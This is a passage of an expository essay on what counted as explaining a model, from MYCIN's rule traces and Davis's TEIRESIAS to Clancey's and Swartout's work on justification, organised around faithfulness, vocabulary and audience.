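# What counted as interpreting a model, from expert-system explanation facilities to mechanistic interpretability

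## Four questions to ask of any explanation of a model

An explanation of a computer model gives a person an account of why or how the model produces its outputs. Researchers have built such explanations since the 1970s, first for programs that advised doctors, and later for credit scores, image classifiers and the networks behind chatbots, but they have not agreed on what an explanation must contain. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that interpretability, the quality most of this work claims to provide, "has no formal technical meaning". Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021), in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence*, still found no clear agreement on what an explanation is or what makes one good. A printout of rules, a bar chart of scores and a diagram of the connections in part of a network have all been called explanations.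 We can compare them by asking four questions: what the explanation is about, what vocabulary it uses, what check it must pass to count as right, and whom it is for.

### What a model is

A model here is a procedure that turns an input into an output. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history as its input variables and return "grant" or "refuse".

The earliest models that came with explanations were expert systems, programs that store the knowledge of human specialists, usually as if-then rules. An expert system has a knowledge base that holds the rules, an interpreter that applies them and an interface where users ask questions. A system for loans might contain the rule "if debts exceed half of yearly income, then refuse". People write these rules and can read them, but when there are hundreds, nobody can see at a glance which ones will apply to a given applicant.

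A learned model gets its content from data. An engineer chooses a general form, such as a weighted sum of the input variables, and runs a training program on thousands of past loans whose outcomes the bank knows. The program adjusts the weights to make the model's outputs match those outcomes as closely as it can. Nobody writes down a reason for any weight. The model may still be short enough to read, since a weighted sum of three variables has only three weights.

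A neural network is a learned model made of many small weighted sums, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total, often one that replaces any negative total with zero. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.5 on income and −1 on debts, both in tens of thousands of dollars. For an applicant with an income of 6 and debts of 2, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the unit's output, called its activation, is 1. With debts of 4, the total is −1 and the activation is 0. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the network's output.

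Each step of this arithmetic is easy to follow, but there are too many steps to follow them all. ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters (weights and similar numbers) and performs about ten billion operations to classify a single picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018).

A language model is a neural network trained on text. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Even a chatbot's short reply comes from dozens of outputs, so asking why it gave that reply is a vaguer question than asking why a bank refused a loan.

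People call a model a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the phrase covers both functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and functions that a company keeps secret. A secret formula may be quite simple, in which case publishing it would help people understand it more than any method of explanation would.

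### What the explanation is about, and in what words

An explanation may be about one output, about the model's whole input-output behaviour, or about the computation inside it. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the model refused a particular applicant. A global explanation, such as how the model treats debts, has to hold for all inputs. Someone could attempt either without looking inside the model, by varying the inputs and watching the outputs. Explaining the internal computation is a separate task, because two networks can refuse exactly the same applicants by different arithmetic. Gilpin and colleagues divide this task into explaining the processing, meaning the steps that lead from an input to an output, and explaining the representation, meaning what information the network holds. They liken the first to a program's execution trace and the second to its data structures.

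A local explanation is weak evidence for a global one. Debts may decide one applicant's refusal but hardly matter for another whose payment history had already settled the case. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, warn that the reasons for a particular decision do not give a user the same information as an account of how the system works in general. Researchers can sometimes narrow the gap by repeating a local measurement over a whole dataset and averaging the results, though an average may hide applicants for whom the pattern reverses.

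Even a single output can be an unclear target. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and reports that people usually ask why an event happened instead of some other event. The refused applicant may want to know why the bank refused the loan when it granted one to a neighbour, or why it did not offer a smaller sum. These questions can have different answers, so readers have to guess which comparison an explanation addresses if it isn't stated. People also expect an explanation to give one or two causes, selected from a possibly endless list.

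Philosophers of science distinguish the thing explained from the material that explains it, and *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) applies that distinction to neural networks. An explanation's vocabulary belongs to the explaining material, and can consist of rules, input variables, past examples, concepts that a person can name, or the network's own units and weights. Gilpin and colleagues note that a neural network can always be explained completely by revealing every parameter and operation, but with ten billion operations per picture, this would help hardly anyone understand it. They therefore judge an explanation by both its completeness and its interpretability, which requires a description simple enough to understand, in words that mean something to the user. Improving one tends to reduce the other.

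Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to an explanation may make it worse or harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. If we replace one law in a deduction with ten laws that jointly entail it, the deduction is still valid. On their view, neural networks are already explainable, and people who call for "explainability" want an explanation they can understand. The argument is sound within its limits, but the whole difficulty then lies in choosing the vocabulary.

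Familiar words do not guarantee a clear meaning either. Lipton observes that the weights of a simple weighted sum look intuitive only if the input variables make sense to the reader, and that they can be fragile even then. In his example, a model may associate vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its input variables also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Calderon and Reichart (2024) write in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that a score for every token of a long document overwhelms the reader, who might get more from an explanation based on a few concepts.

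The choice of words also depends on when the explaining starts. If designers restrict a model from the outset so that people can read it, an explanation can use the model's own terms. A post-hoc explanation describes a finished model that was not built to be read. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for explaining models post-hoc and treating every model as a black-box function, because the engineer can then choose any model and the explainer any vocabulary. But the words of such an explanation need not correspond to anything the model computes.

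### Faithfulness and plausibility

Rudin gives an example of a badly misleading explanation. Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with, so a second model fitted to imitate the first could reproduce its predictions fairly well with a rule that the person will be arrested "because they are black". This rule might accurately summarize the first model's outputs, but it is false as an account of how that model computes them.

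The race rule could score well on fidelity, the rate at which a substitute model gives the same outputs as the model it stands for. But it fails on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how the model reaches its output.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Either can occur without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce fluent reasons for a model's decision, with no guarantee that the model used them. A full printout of a network's operations is faithful but unconvincing to people. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation shown to a judge who mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning about a defendant.

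Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that human approval cannot test faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model reached its output, so they can only rate how plausible the explanation is. An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each prediction by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the explanations of correct predictions more convincing, so they would rely on the model at the right moments and do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had used.

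Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of whether an explanation is faithful rest on three assumptions. Some tests assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. Others assume that a model reasons similarly when it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it counts against a method if its explanations change a lot when the input changes slightly. The remaining tests assume that parts of an input contribute independently and that some contribute more than others, so researchers erase the parts an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and Rudin's example counts directly against the first.

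They also doubt that an explanation can be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and the loss will show on some input. A critic can always find that input, which is why so many papers show that one method or another is unfaithful. They would prefer a graded standard, under which researchers establish for which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough to use. This is more useful than a yes-or-no test, but they only proposed it and left others to work out the measures.

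Explanations from models that people can supposedly read also need checking. Rudin holds that such models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other. They cite attention, a mechanism in many networks that assigns weights to parts of the input. Some researchers took those weights as self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on this. The warning matters little for a sum with three weights, because the explanation is the computation. It matters more for hybrid designs, in which an opaque network extracts readable concepts from the input and a simple model combines them, because a reader can follow only the second step.

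A faithful explanation also doesn't show that the model is right, since the rule it reports may be a bad one. A justification is a reason why the rule holds in the world, and a record of the model's steps contains one only if somebody has put it there.

### Whom the explanation is for

In Calderon and Reichart's examples, a physician who uses a model on a patient needs a local explanation, while a scientist looking for a general pattern needs a global one. A developer may want to know what individual components do in order to repair them. A regulator might be satisfied with evidence that the model performs equally well on two groups of people, without an explanation of any single decision. To look for such differences in practice, Calderon and Reichart retrieved over 14,000 papers and had a language model select about 2,000 relevant ones and label the kind of explanation in each. Its labels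 agreed with those of human experts over 90% of the time. Explanations of internal components were rare outside research on language processing. Researchers in other fields favoured two post-hoc methods, LIME and SHAP, and Calderon and Reichart suspect that convenient software is part of the reason. Publication counts measure how often researchers used a method, not whether another would have served them better.

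Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that lay users might prefer a less accurate explanation that they can understand, and experts a more precise and technical one. This is reasonable but risky, since simplifying an explanation for the reader's comfort can easily make it plausible but unfaithful to the model. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to simplify an explanation to increase trust if users cannot understand the limits of the simplification. Miller argues that the people who build a model are not good judges of what outsiders will find useful. The vocabulary and amount of detail can properly depend on the audience, but whether the explanation is true of the model does not.

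### "Interpret" and "explain"

Authors use "interpret" and "explain", and the related nouns, inconsistently. Rudin calls a model interpretable when its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or matches known structure in its subject, for instance by limiting the number of variables. An "explanation", in the usage she criticizes, is a separate model that replicates most of a black box's behaviour. She prefers interpretable models and wants people to stop calling such approximations explanations.

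Gilpin and colleagues rank the two terms in the opposite order. They define interpretability as describing a system's internals in a way people understand, and they consider it only a first step. An explainable model must also be complete, able to give relevant answers to questions, and open to audit. They write that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that the reverse is not always true. "Explainable" may therefore be a warning in one paper and praise in another. Jacovi and Goldberg treat the two terms as synonyms, and Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as taking an explanation and producing a more understandable one.

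There is still no agreement on how "interpretability" and "explainability" differ. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants considered the terms interchangeable, while 10 of the 15 tied interpretability to understanding the model's inner workings. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, lists three competing positions: that interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, that explainability implies interpretability, and that the two are synonyms. The verb in a paper's title, whether "interpret" or "explain", is therefore a poor guide to what its methods deliver, and the four questions are a better one.

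### When the main approaches appeared

Rule traces came first, in the 1970s. MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infections, could replay the rules it had applied. Readable models learned from data, such as decision trees and rule lists, followed in the 1980s. The CART algorithm for decision trees dates from 1984. In the 1990s, as interest in explaining expert systems faded, researchers began to extract rules from neural networks, which then had few layers. LIME, introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around one prediction. SHAP, introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the input variables. Since 2020, researchers have also studied circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that they claim carry out a particular task.

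## Rule traces in MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to help doctors choose antibiotics for bacterial infections, starting with infections of the blood. Doctors often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism, which takes 24 to 48 hours or longer. In *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) wanted a program that could explain its results coherently instead of being a "black box". They give this as perhaps their main reason for building MYCIN from symbolic rules instead of relying entirely on statistics. MYCIN's rule traces recorded the order and structure in which the program had applied its rules.

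### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Each had a premise, made up of conditions, and usually a conclusion. Under one rule, if the patient has a bacterial infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

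MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, a procedure called backward chaining. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes how every consultation began with a single rule: if the patient has an organism that needs treatment, list the drugs that may work and pick the best. To test the condition, MYCIN looked up the rules that could settle it. One of them depended on whether the organism was causing significant disease, so that became a new goal. A rule for that goal depended on whether the culture came from a sterile site. MYCIN had no rule for determining the site, so it asked the doctor. For laboratory results, MYCIN asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor didn't know.

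MYCIN used backward chaining, so it asked almost every question to evaluate a particular rule. Its whole explanation facility depended on this link between questions and rules.

MYCIN also attached a certainty factor to every fact and conclusion, from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true), with 0 for no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. A premise took the certainty of its least certain condition. In Shortliffe's example, an organism is gram-negative with certainty 1.0 (the result of a standard staining test), a rod with certainty 0.8 and aerobic with certainty 0.6, so the premise gets 0.6. The rule has its own certainty factor of 0.8, supplied by a medical expert, so the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If another rule supported the same conclusion with certainty Y, MYCIN combined it with the existing certainty X as X + Y(1 − X). Support of 0.5 from a second rule would raise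 the 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. MYCIN treated a value as unknown if its certainty lay between −0.2 and 0.2, a threshold the team set empirically.

The team did not treat these numbers as probabilities, though they look like them. It had started from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but gradually rejected a purely probabilistic interpretation, as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts. When MYCIN printed a rule, it also put the number into words. Evidence was described as "strongly suggestive" at 0.8 or above, "suggestive" from 0.4 up to 0.8, and "weakly suggestive" below 0.4.

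### From a debugging command to a history tree

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's later account, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the rule MYCIN was currently considering in LISP, the language the program was written in. At the weekly research meetings, the team agreed that showing doctors the rule in English would partly justify the question MYCIN was asking them. By 1973, a user could type RULE in reply to a question and read the current rule in English, but the facility did nothing more.

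In the same year Gorry, who had worked with a group at MIT on a program for diagnosing kidney failure, argued that experts could improve a program directly only if it explained its actions in terms a physician could understand. Experts had to see the steps of a deduction to correct them. Gorry persuaded the Stanford team, but RULE showed only one step of a chain. Randall Davis, who had joined the project, replaced it with WHY, which a user could repeat to move up the chain rule by rule, and added HOW to move down it. Both were part of TEIRESIAS, the program he wrote to explain MYCIN's behaviour and help experts add rules to it.

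MYCIN answered WHY and HOW from a record of what it had done. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe this record, the history tree, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node stands for a goal, such as identifying an organism, and shows whether MYCIN pursued it by asking the doctor, trying rules or both. For each rule, the tree shows whether it succeeded and, if not, which clause of its premise failed. When a rule needed a fact that MYCIN did not have, the search for that fact became a new node below that rule.

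The facility also had to turn rules into English. MYCIN's rules used a library of only 60 basic functions, each with a template describing its arguments. The function SAME, for instance, takes an object, a property and a value, so the condition (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) becomes "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg". The properties had stock phrases too, with an asterisk in place of the object's name. The program assembled each sentence from these pieces. The English was stilted, but nobody had to write a description of a new rule if it used the standard functions. Shortliffe prints an earlier version of RULE037, the rule in the exchange below, with different conditions and no mention of hospitals. The program translated whichever version was in force, so the explanation always matched the current rule.

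### The hospital question

In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. Because "why" can mean several things, MYCIN first restates the question as asking why the information is important. It then answers that the information will help determine the category of the organism, and prints RULE037 in two parts. The first part lists what MYCIN has already established, which is that the organism is gram-negative, a rod, and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The second part says that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, which is the condition still open, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN ends with the rule's further conclusion, weak evidence (0.1)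 for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

In the history tree, the hospital question is a node, the organism's category is the node above it, and RULE037 links them. The WHY command moves up one link and displays that rule.

The doctor types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. MYCIN moves up another link and prints RULE003, which it is using to find the organism's identity. MYCIN has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. Under RULE003, if the organism has the same oxygen requirements as at least one known member of its category, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that each matching member is its identity. The category matters because it supplies the list of candidates.

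The HOW command traces MYCIN's reasoning in the opposite direction from WHY. For example, when the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is gram-negative, MYCIN cites the doctor's own answer to question 11. That branch of the tree ends there because the fact came from outside the program. If a fact came from rules instead, HOW lists them, and the doctor can ask how MYCIN used each one. For a goal that is still open, HOW lists the rules MYCIN is using now and those it will try later.

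In the version of this example in Davis's *Explanation* (1980), his chapter on TEIRESIAS, MYCIN answers a HOW question about the third condition, that the organism is facultative, by citing two rules. RULE027 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism is facultative, and RULE033 gave evidence of 0.2 that it is not. MYCIN kept evidence for and against a statement separately and took the difference, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.2, so the condition counts as established.

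The WHY answer listed the condition as already established and printed the rule's certainty factor, 0.8, but not the condition's certainty, 0.6. A premise is only as certain as its least certain condition, so even if the doctor is certain of all the other answers, the conclusion about the organism's family gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. In MYCIN's wording, that lowers the evidence from "strongly suggestive" to "suggestive". One HOW question would have revealed the 0.6, but a doctor who stopped at WHY would read a correct statement of the rule and could easily overestimate the conclusion in this case.

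The result also depends on how the program represents and combines the evidence. In the exchange as Scott and colleagues print it, the 0.2 supports a rival value, anaerobic, so MYCIN subtracts nothing and reports 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. *Certainty Factor Combination*, an undated University of Texas page, gives a different formula for conflicting evidence. It divides the difference between the two numbers by 1 minus the smaller one, so 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

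After the consultation, doctors could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion. Its answers depended on the record of failed clauses. In one of Scott and colleagues' examples, the user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program finds the rule that could have concluded streptococcus and reports that the rule's second clause, which requires a coccus (a round bacterium), was already known to be false, so MYCIN never tried the rule. The user then asks why the organism can't be a coccus. MYCIN replies that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

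### Davis's conditions for a replay

All of this assumes that playing back what a program did can explain why it did it. Davis said openly that he was assuming a recap of the program's actions can be an effective explanation if the designer chooses the right level of detail. This assumption makes producing explanations much easier, because the program only has to record events and play them back, without simplifying or reinterpreting them. Davis also thought the assumption was perhaps the greatest limitation of his approach.

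He set three conditions for the level of detail and illustrated them with a chess program. First, the level has to be detailed enough to show how the program chooses a move. If the program reports only that it "picked the best choice", the user learns nothing about how it chooses. Second, the level has to be high enough for the operations to mean something to the user. A list of the computer's register operations would lose all connection with chess. Third, the level has to be complete enough for the operations in the account to produce all of the behaviour. If the search procedure has subtle side effects, the designer may find no level that accounts for them without including irrelevant detail.

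For MYCIN, Davis chose the application of one rule as the smallest event to record. He thought this choice met all three requirements, though it was complete only in general. Some rule authors had ordered the conditions in a premise so that MYCIN would look into certain matters first. Shortliffe describes putting conditions that many rules share at the front, where they screen out hopeless rules early. The system did not mark which rules had been ordered deliberately, and Davis admitted that when users found an explanation cryptic, this sort of incompleteness was often the reason.

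A second assumption was that the user has some framework in which the recorded events make sense. MYCIN's tree of goals provided one. Davis argued that doctors would find it natural because experts had written the rules to try to formalize their own knowledge, and because everyone is familiar with inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Both reasons are plausible, but *Explanation* reports no trial with doctors, and Davis conceded that he had not tried to prove the claim formally.

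Davis also ranked his design criteria, putting accuracy first, then comprehensibility, and then convenience, which covered ease of use, power and speed. When two of them conflicted, he followed the higher-ranked one. He reports several temptations, most of them from the wish to be comprehensible, to "dress things up just a bit" and hide the less impressive parts of MYCIN's behaviour. He resisted because he needed the explanations for debugging, and a flattering account of a faulty program would be useless for that. In the terms of the previous section, he put faithfulness ahead of plausibility, 40 years before Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on the distinction.

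The ranking caused practical problems. MYCIN asked the first eight or nine questions of a consultation while it was setting itself up, using some nonstandard mechanisms. These questions looked like any others, but a doctor who typed WHY could run into operations that would take a long discussion to explain. MYCIN also asked certain standard questions, such as the site of a culture, as soon as a culture came up, because doctors expected them early. No rule had prompted these questions, so WHY had no rule to show. Davis wrote a special routine for them rather than let the program display some rule that happened to use the answer. The routine replied that the site is one of the standard things to determine about a culture. It then counted the rules that used the site and graded it as "very important", "significant" or "relevant" for each purpose.

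### A dial for detail

Even at the right level, a trace can include steps that are too obvious to be useful. One of MYCIN's rules concludes that an organism is a gram-positive rod if it is gram-positive and a rod, and few doctors need to see that step. Davis wanted to let users skip such steps, so he needed to measure how informative each one was. He used −log(CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor, and called this a very rough analogy to information theory. A rule with a certainty factor of 1.0 carries no information by this measure, since log 1 = 0, and the value grows as the rule becomes less certain. With natural logarithms, a rule at 0.9 carries about 0.11 and a rule at 0.3 about 1.20.

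To use this measure, the doctor adds a number to the WHY command. The program scales the total distance from the current question to the top of the goal tree to 10, so "WHY 4" requests a step four tenths of the way up. In Davis's example, MYCIN has asked whether the culture contained a significant number of organisms. The next three rules in the chain have certainty factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9. Their distances are about 0.105, 0 and 0.105, which add up to 0.21, or roughly two fifths of the whole. "WHY 4" therefore combines the three rules into one answer, that MYCIN is asking about the numbers in order to determine which organisms the therapy should cover. The answer omits the two intermediate goals, which are to determine whether the organism is causing significant disease and where the infection is located. If the answer is too condensed, the doctor can type EXPLAIN to see the same stretch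 in full, or EXPLAIN 2 to see it in steps about half as big.

Davis made only modest claims for the formula. Certainty factors are not probabilities, so their logarithms may not mean anything, and the measure ignores what the user already knows. He valued it as a way to make explanations relatively longer or shorter. He also treats rules with a factor of 1.0 as definitional, but one of his own examples, RULE162, has that factor and concludes that therapy should cover *Bacteroides* if the culture came from blood, the organism entered through the gut and the patient's defences are weakened. The measure assigns no information to this fairly important medical advice because it wrongly equates being certain with being obvious.

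### Finding a missing rule

Davis demonstrated how to debug with traces in a full consultation, after removing one rule from MYCIN to create an error. At the end of the session, MYCIN names *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as possible causes, and the expert objects to the second. TEIRESIAS shows the rule responsible, which applies only if the organism's category is unknown. The expert asks HOW MYCIN established that the category was unknown. In debugging mode, the answer includes two rules that failed, which ordinary users would not see. One requires an infection caught in hospital, which this patient does not have. The other is for meningitis in babies up to about two months old. The expert concludes that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category and begins to enter a new rule.

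It took three questions to trace a wrong answer to a gap in the rules. But Davis had planted the error, so the demonstration doesn't show how often experts would find errors they did not know about. The expert also had to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong before tracing it.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* later named five overlapping purposes for explanation:

- **Understanding:** builders and users need to know what is in the rules and how the program reasons, in order to maintain it and use it well.
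- **Debugging:** builders add rules bit by bit and have to find the faults as they go.
- **Education:** users who learn something from a system are likely to come back to it.
- **Acceptance:** people who find the reasoning sensible on several test cases will be readier to trust the system on new ones.
- **Persuasion:** doctors are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, so they must understand the advice and sometimes need convincing that it is right.

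The original RULE command served only the second of these purposes. Acceptance was also an early concern, and the team later surveyed physicians about it. A programmer looking for a fault needs an accurate trace, however unflattering, but an inaccurate explanation could win acceptance or persuade a doctor just as well if it were convincing. Davis's ranking protected users against such explanations, because doctors and programmers got their explanations from the same record.

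### What a replay could not reach

The trace covered only rules, and MYCIN did not use rules for everything. Davis considered drug selection the most serious gap. The program tried to recommend as few drugs as possible, with few side effects, while covering all the likely organisms. Much of this was done in complicated LISP code that the explanation facility could not read. In a sample consultation from 1975, MYCIN lists six possible organisms and recommends gentamicin for five of them and clindamycin for the sixth. Its next choice is chloramphenicol for five and gentamicin for the remaining one. A doctor who consulted MYCIN about which drugs to prescribe could trace how each organism got onto the list, but could not trace most of the procedure that ranked the first pair of drugs above the second. Davis considered either putting everything into rules or giving the facility several frameworks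 besides the goal tree. He doubted that rules suited every task, and he had not yet explored the other idea. Clancey took up the rule-based approach for drug selection.

WHY also had a single fixed meaning. A doctor might want to know why MYCIN asked about one thing instead of another, the kind of comparison Miller found people usually have in mind when they ask why. Davis recognized this as a valid question about the system, but the facility could not answer it. It also could not give the medical reasons behind a rule, because nobody had put them into the system.

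Replaying the steps of some other kinds of program would not explain them at all. Davis's first example was a program that calculates the properties of a complex electrical network. Repeating its arithmetic would teach the user little physics, because somebody would still have to interpret each number. His second was a program that diagnoses diseases with Bayes' theorem. It may work well, but its calculations do not resemble the way doctors usually reason, so he saw no level of detail at which a replay would make sense to a doctor unfamiliar with the mathematics. Replaying a neural network's calculations presents the same difficulty, with billions of steps instead of a few dozen.

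Davis concluded that designers who want explanations must plan for them early, because the requirement restricts the methods a program can use. An experienced programmer can read unfamiliar code and explain it, but nobody knew general principles by which a program could do the same. TEIRESIAS could not do it even for MYCIN. Its representation of how MYCIN worked was only implicit in the way Davis had organized the explanation code, and almost any change to MYCIN's control procedure meant rewriting that code. He wrote that explanation could not at that time be "tacked on to an existing system", which ruled out what later researchers would call post-hoc explanation.

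## Reasons the rule trace left out

Davis's traces accurately reported which rules MYCIN had used. William Clancey discovered how much they omitted when he built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. He had assumed that rules good enough to diagnose infections would also make good teaching material. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) recalls his surprise at how little the explanation facility could help a student. A student could read every rule in a chain without learning why any of them was right, or why MYCIN had used it at that point.

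### Two rules without their reasons

In one of Clancey's examples, MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether a patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times. MYCIN first prints RULE343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. It then prints RULE395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. Finally it prints RULE543, which applies if the patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. In that case, there is evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

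When the doctor answers that the patient is not a compromised host, MYCIN concludes, without asking, that the patient has had no steroids. A doctor who asks how MYCIN knew can use the trace to follow the conclusion back to that one answer and dispute it. But the trace doesn't explain what steroids have to do with *E. coli*, because MYCIN has no record that steroids impair the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection.

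Clancey's second example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight years old. The drug binds to minerals in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, so doctors avoid giving it to young children. The rule contains only the child's age and the advice, and the steps between them appear nowhere in the program. A trace of the rule would therefore be faithful and complete but would not justify the advice.

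The missing steps matter when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving young children tetracycline exists because the drug stains their teeth can decide to prescribe it anyway if the infection might kill the child. Without knowing that reason, the doctor would have no basis for breaking the rule.

Clancey found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps in their reasoning are the same for every patient, so experts don't need to go through them each time and learn to go straight from the data to the conclusion. Rules written from such expertise leave the steps out too.

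Adding the missing reasons raises the problem of where to stop. Explaining how tetracycline discolours teeth soon leads to the chemistry of binding, and every step could have its own justification. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches a concept they already know, such as an undesirable change to the body. But an explanation can satisfy people without being true. Medical students have long learned that "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited that explanation, though it is still a good memory aid.

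Some rules need much less explanation. Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules by what makes them correct. A rule that a male patient is not pregnant rests on a fact about the world, and a rule that identifies an organism by its shape and staining rests on the properties of that class of organism. Pointing this out is enough to explain either rule. Rules that rest on a causal process, such as the two discussed earlier, need an account of that process.

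### Why one question comes before another

Clancey divided what was missing into strategy, structure and support. Strategy is a plan for ordering goals and hypotheses, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. Structure is the set of classifications needed to apply such a plan to medicine, such as a list of which causes of bacterial meningitis are common. MYCIN's knowledge base lacked even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Support is the justification for a rule.

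Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation facilities, illustrates three kinds of explanation with a car whose engine has died because of a clogged fuel filter. A trace would cite the driver's report that the engine spluttered and the rule linking this symptom to the filter. A strategic explanation would add that the program checked the fuel system before two other systems because the symptoms pointed there. A justification of the conclusion would have to explain that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

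MYCIN's handling of strategy was especially confusing because some of its ordering was deliberate and some was accidental. RULE535 links alcoholism to meningitis and shares its first three conditions with RULE543, the steroids rule. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It therefore considered alcoholism before steroids only because 535 comes before 543, not for any medical reason.

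The order of conditions within a rule reflects its authors' reasoning. Both rules check for meningitis before they check whether it is bacterial, because their authors worked from general categories to specific ones. RULE535 also checks that the patient is over 17 before it considers alcoholism, because its authors assumed that children are not alcoholics. The age condition is there to prevent a pointless question, but a trace prints it like any other condition. Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to work out what purpose each condition served.

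He also wrote a program to supply some of the missing support. It restated 40 rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs and makes the patient a compromised host. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

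Clancey argued that rewriting MYCIN to reason through these steps itself would often be inappropriate, because doctors cannot confirm most of the steps directly and frequently infer where an organism entered from the diagnosis, rather than the reverse. A justification may therefore describe reasoning that neither the program nor the expert uses to reach a conclusion. It meets a different standard from faithfulness, and an explanation can meet either standard without the other.

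### XPLAIN and the saved derivation

William Swartout found the same gap at MIT in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous in excess. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes how he had medical students and fellows run the program in 1979 and ask questions aloud. When one of them asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

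The adviser could only translate its code and its trace into English. When it checked for myxedema, a thyroid disease, it reported adding myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removing it from the "degradable conditions" and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was record-keeping, and a doctor had to infer from the last item that the program would lower the dose.

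Programmers had known the medical reasons when they wrote the code, but the code ran correctly without those reasons. To solve this, Swartout built a system called XPLAIN, in which another program wrote the adviser and recorded how it did so. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) gives the fullest account of the system.

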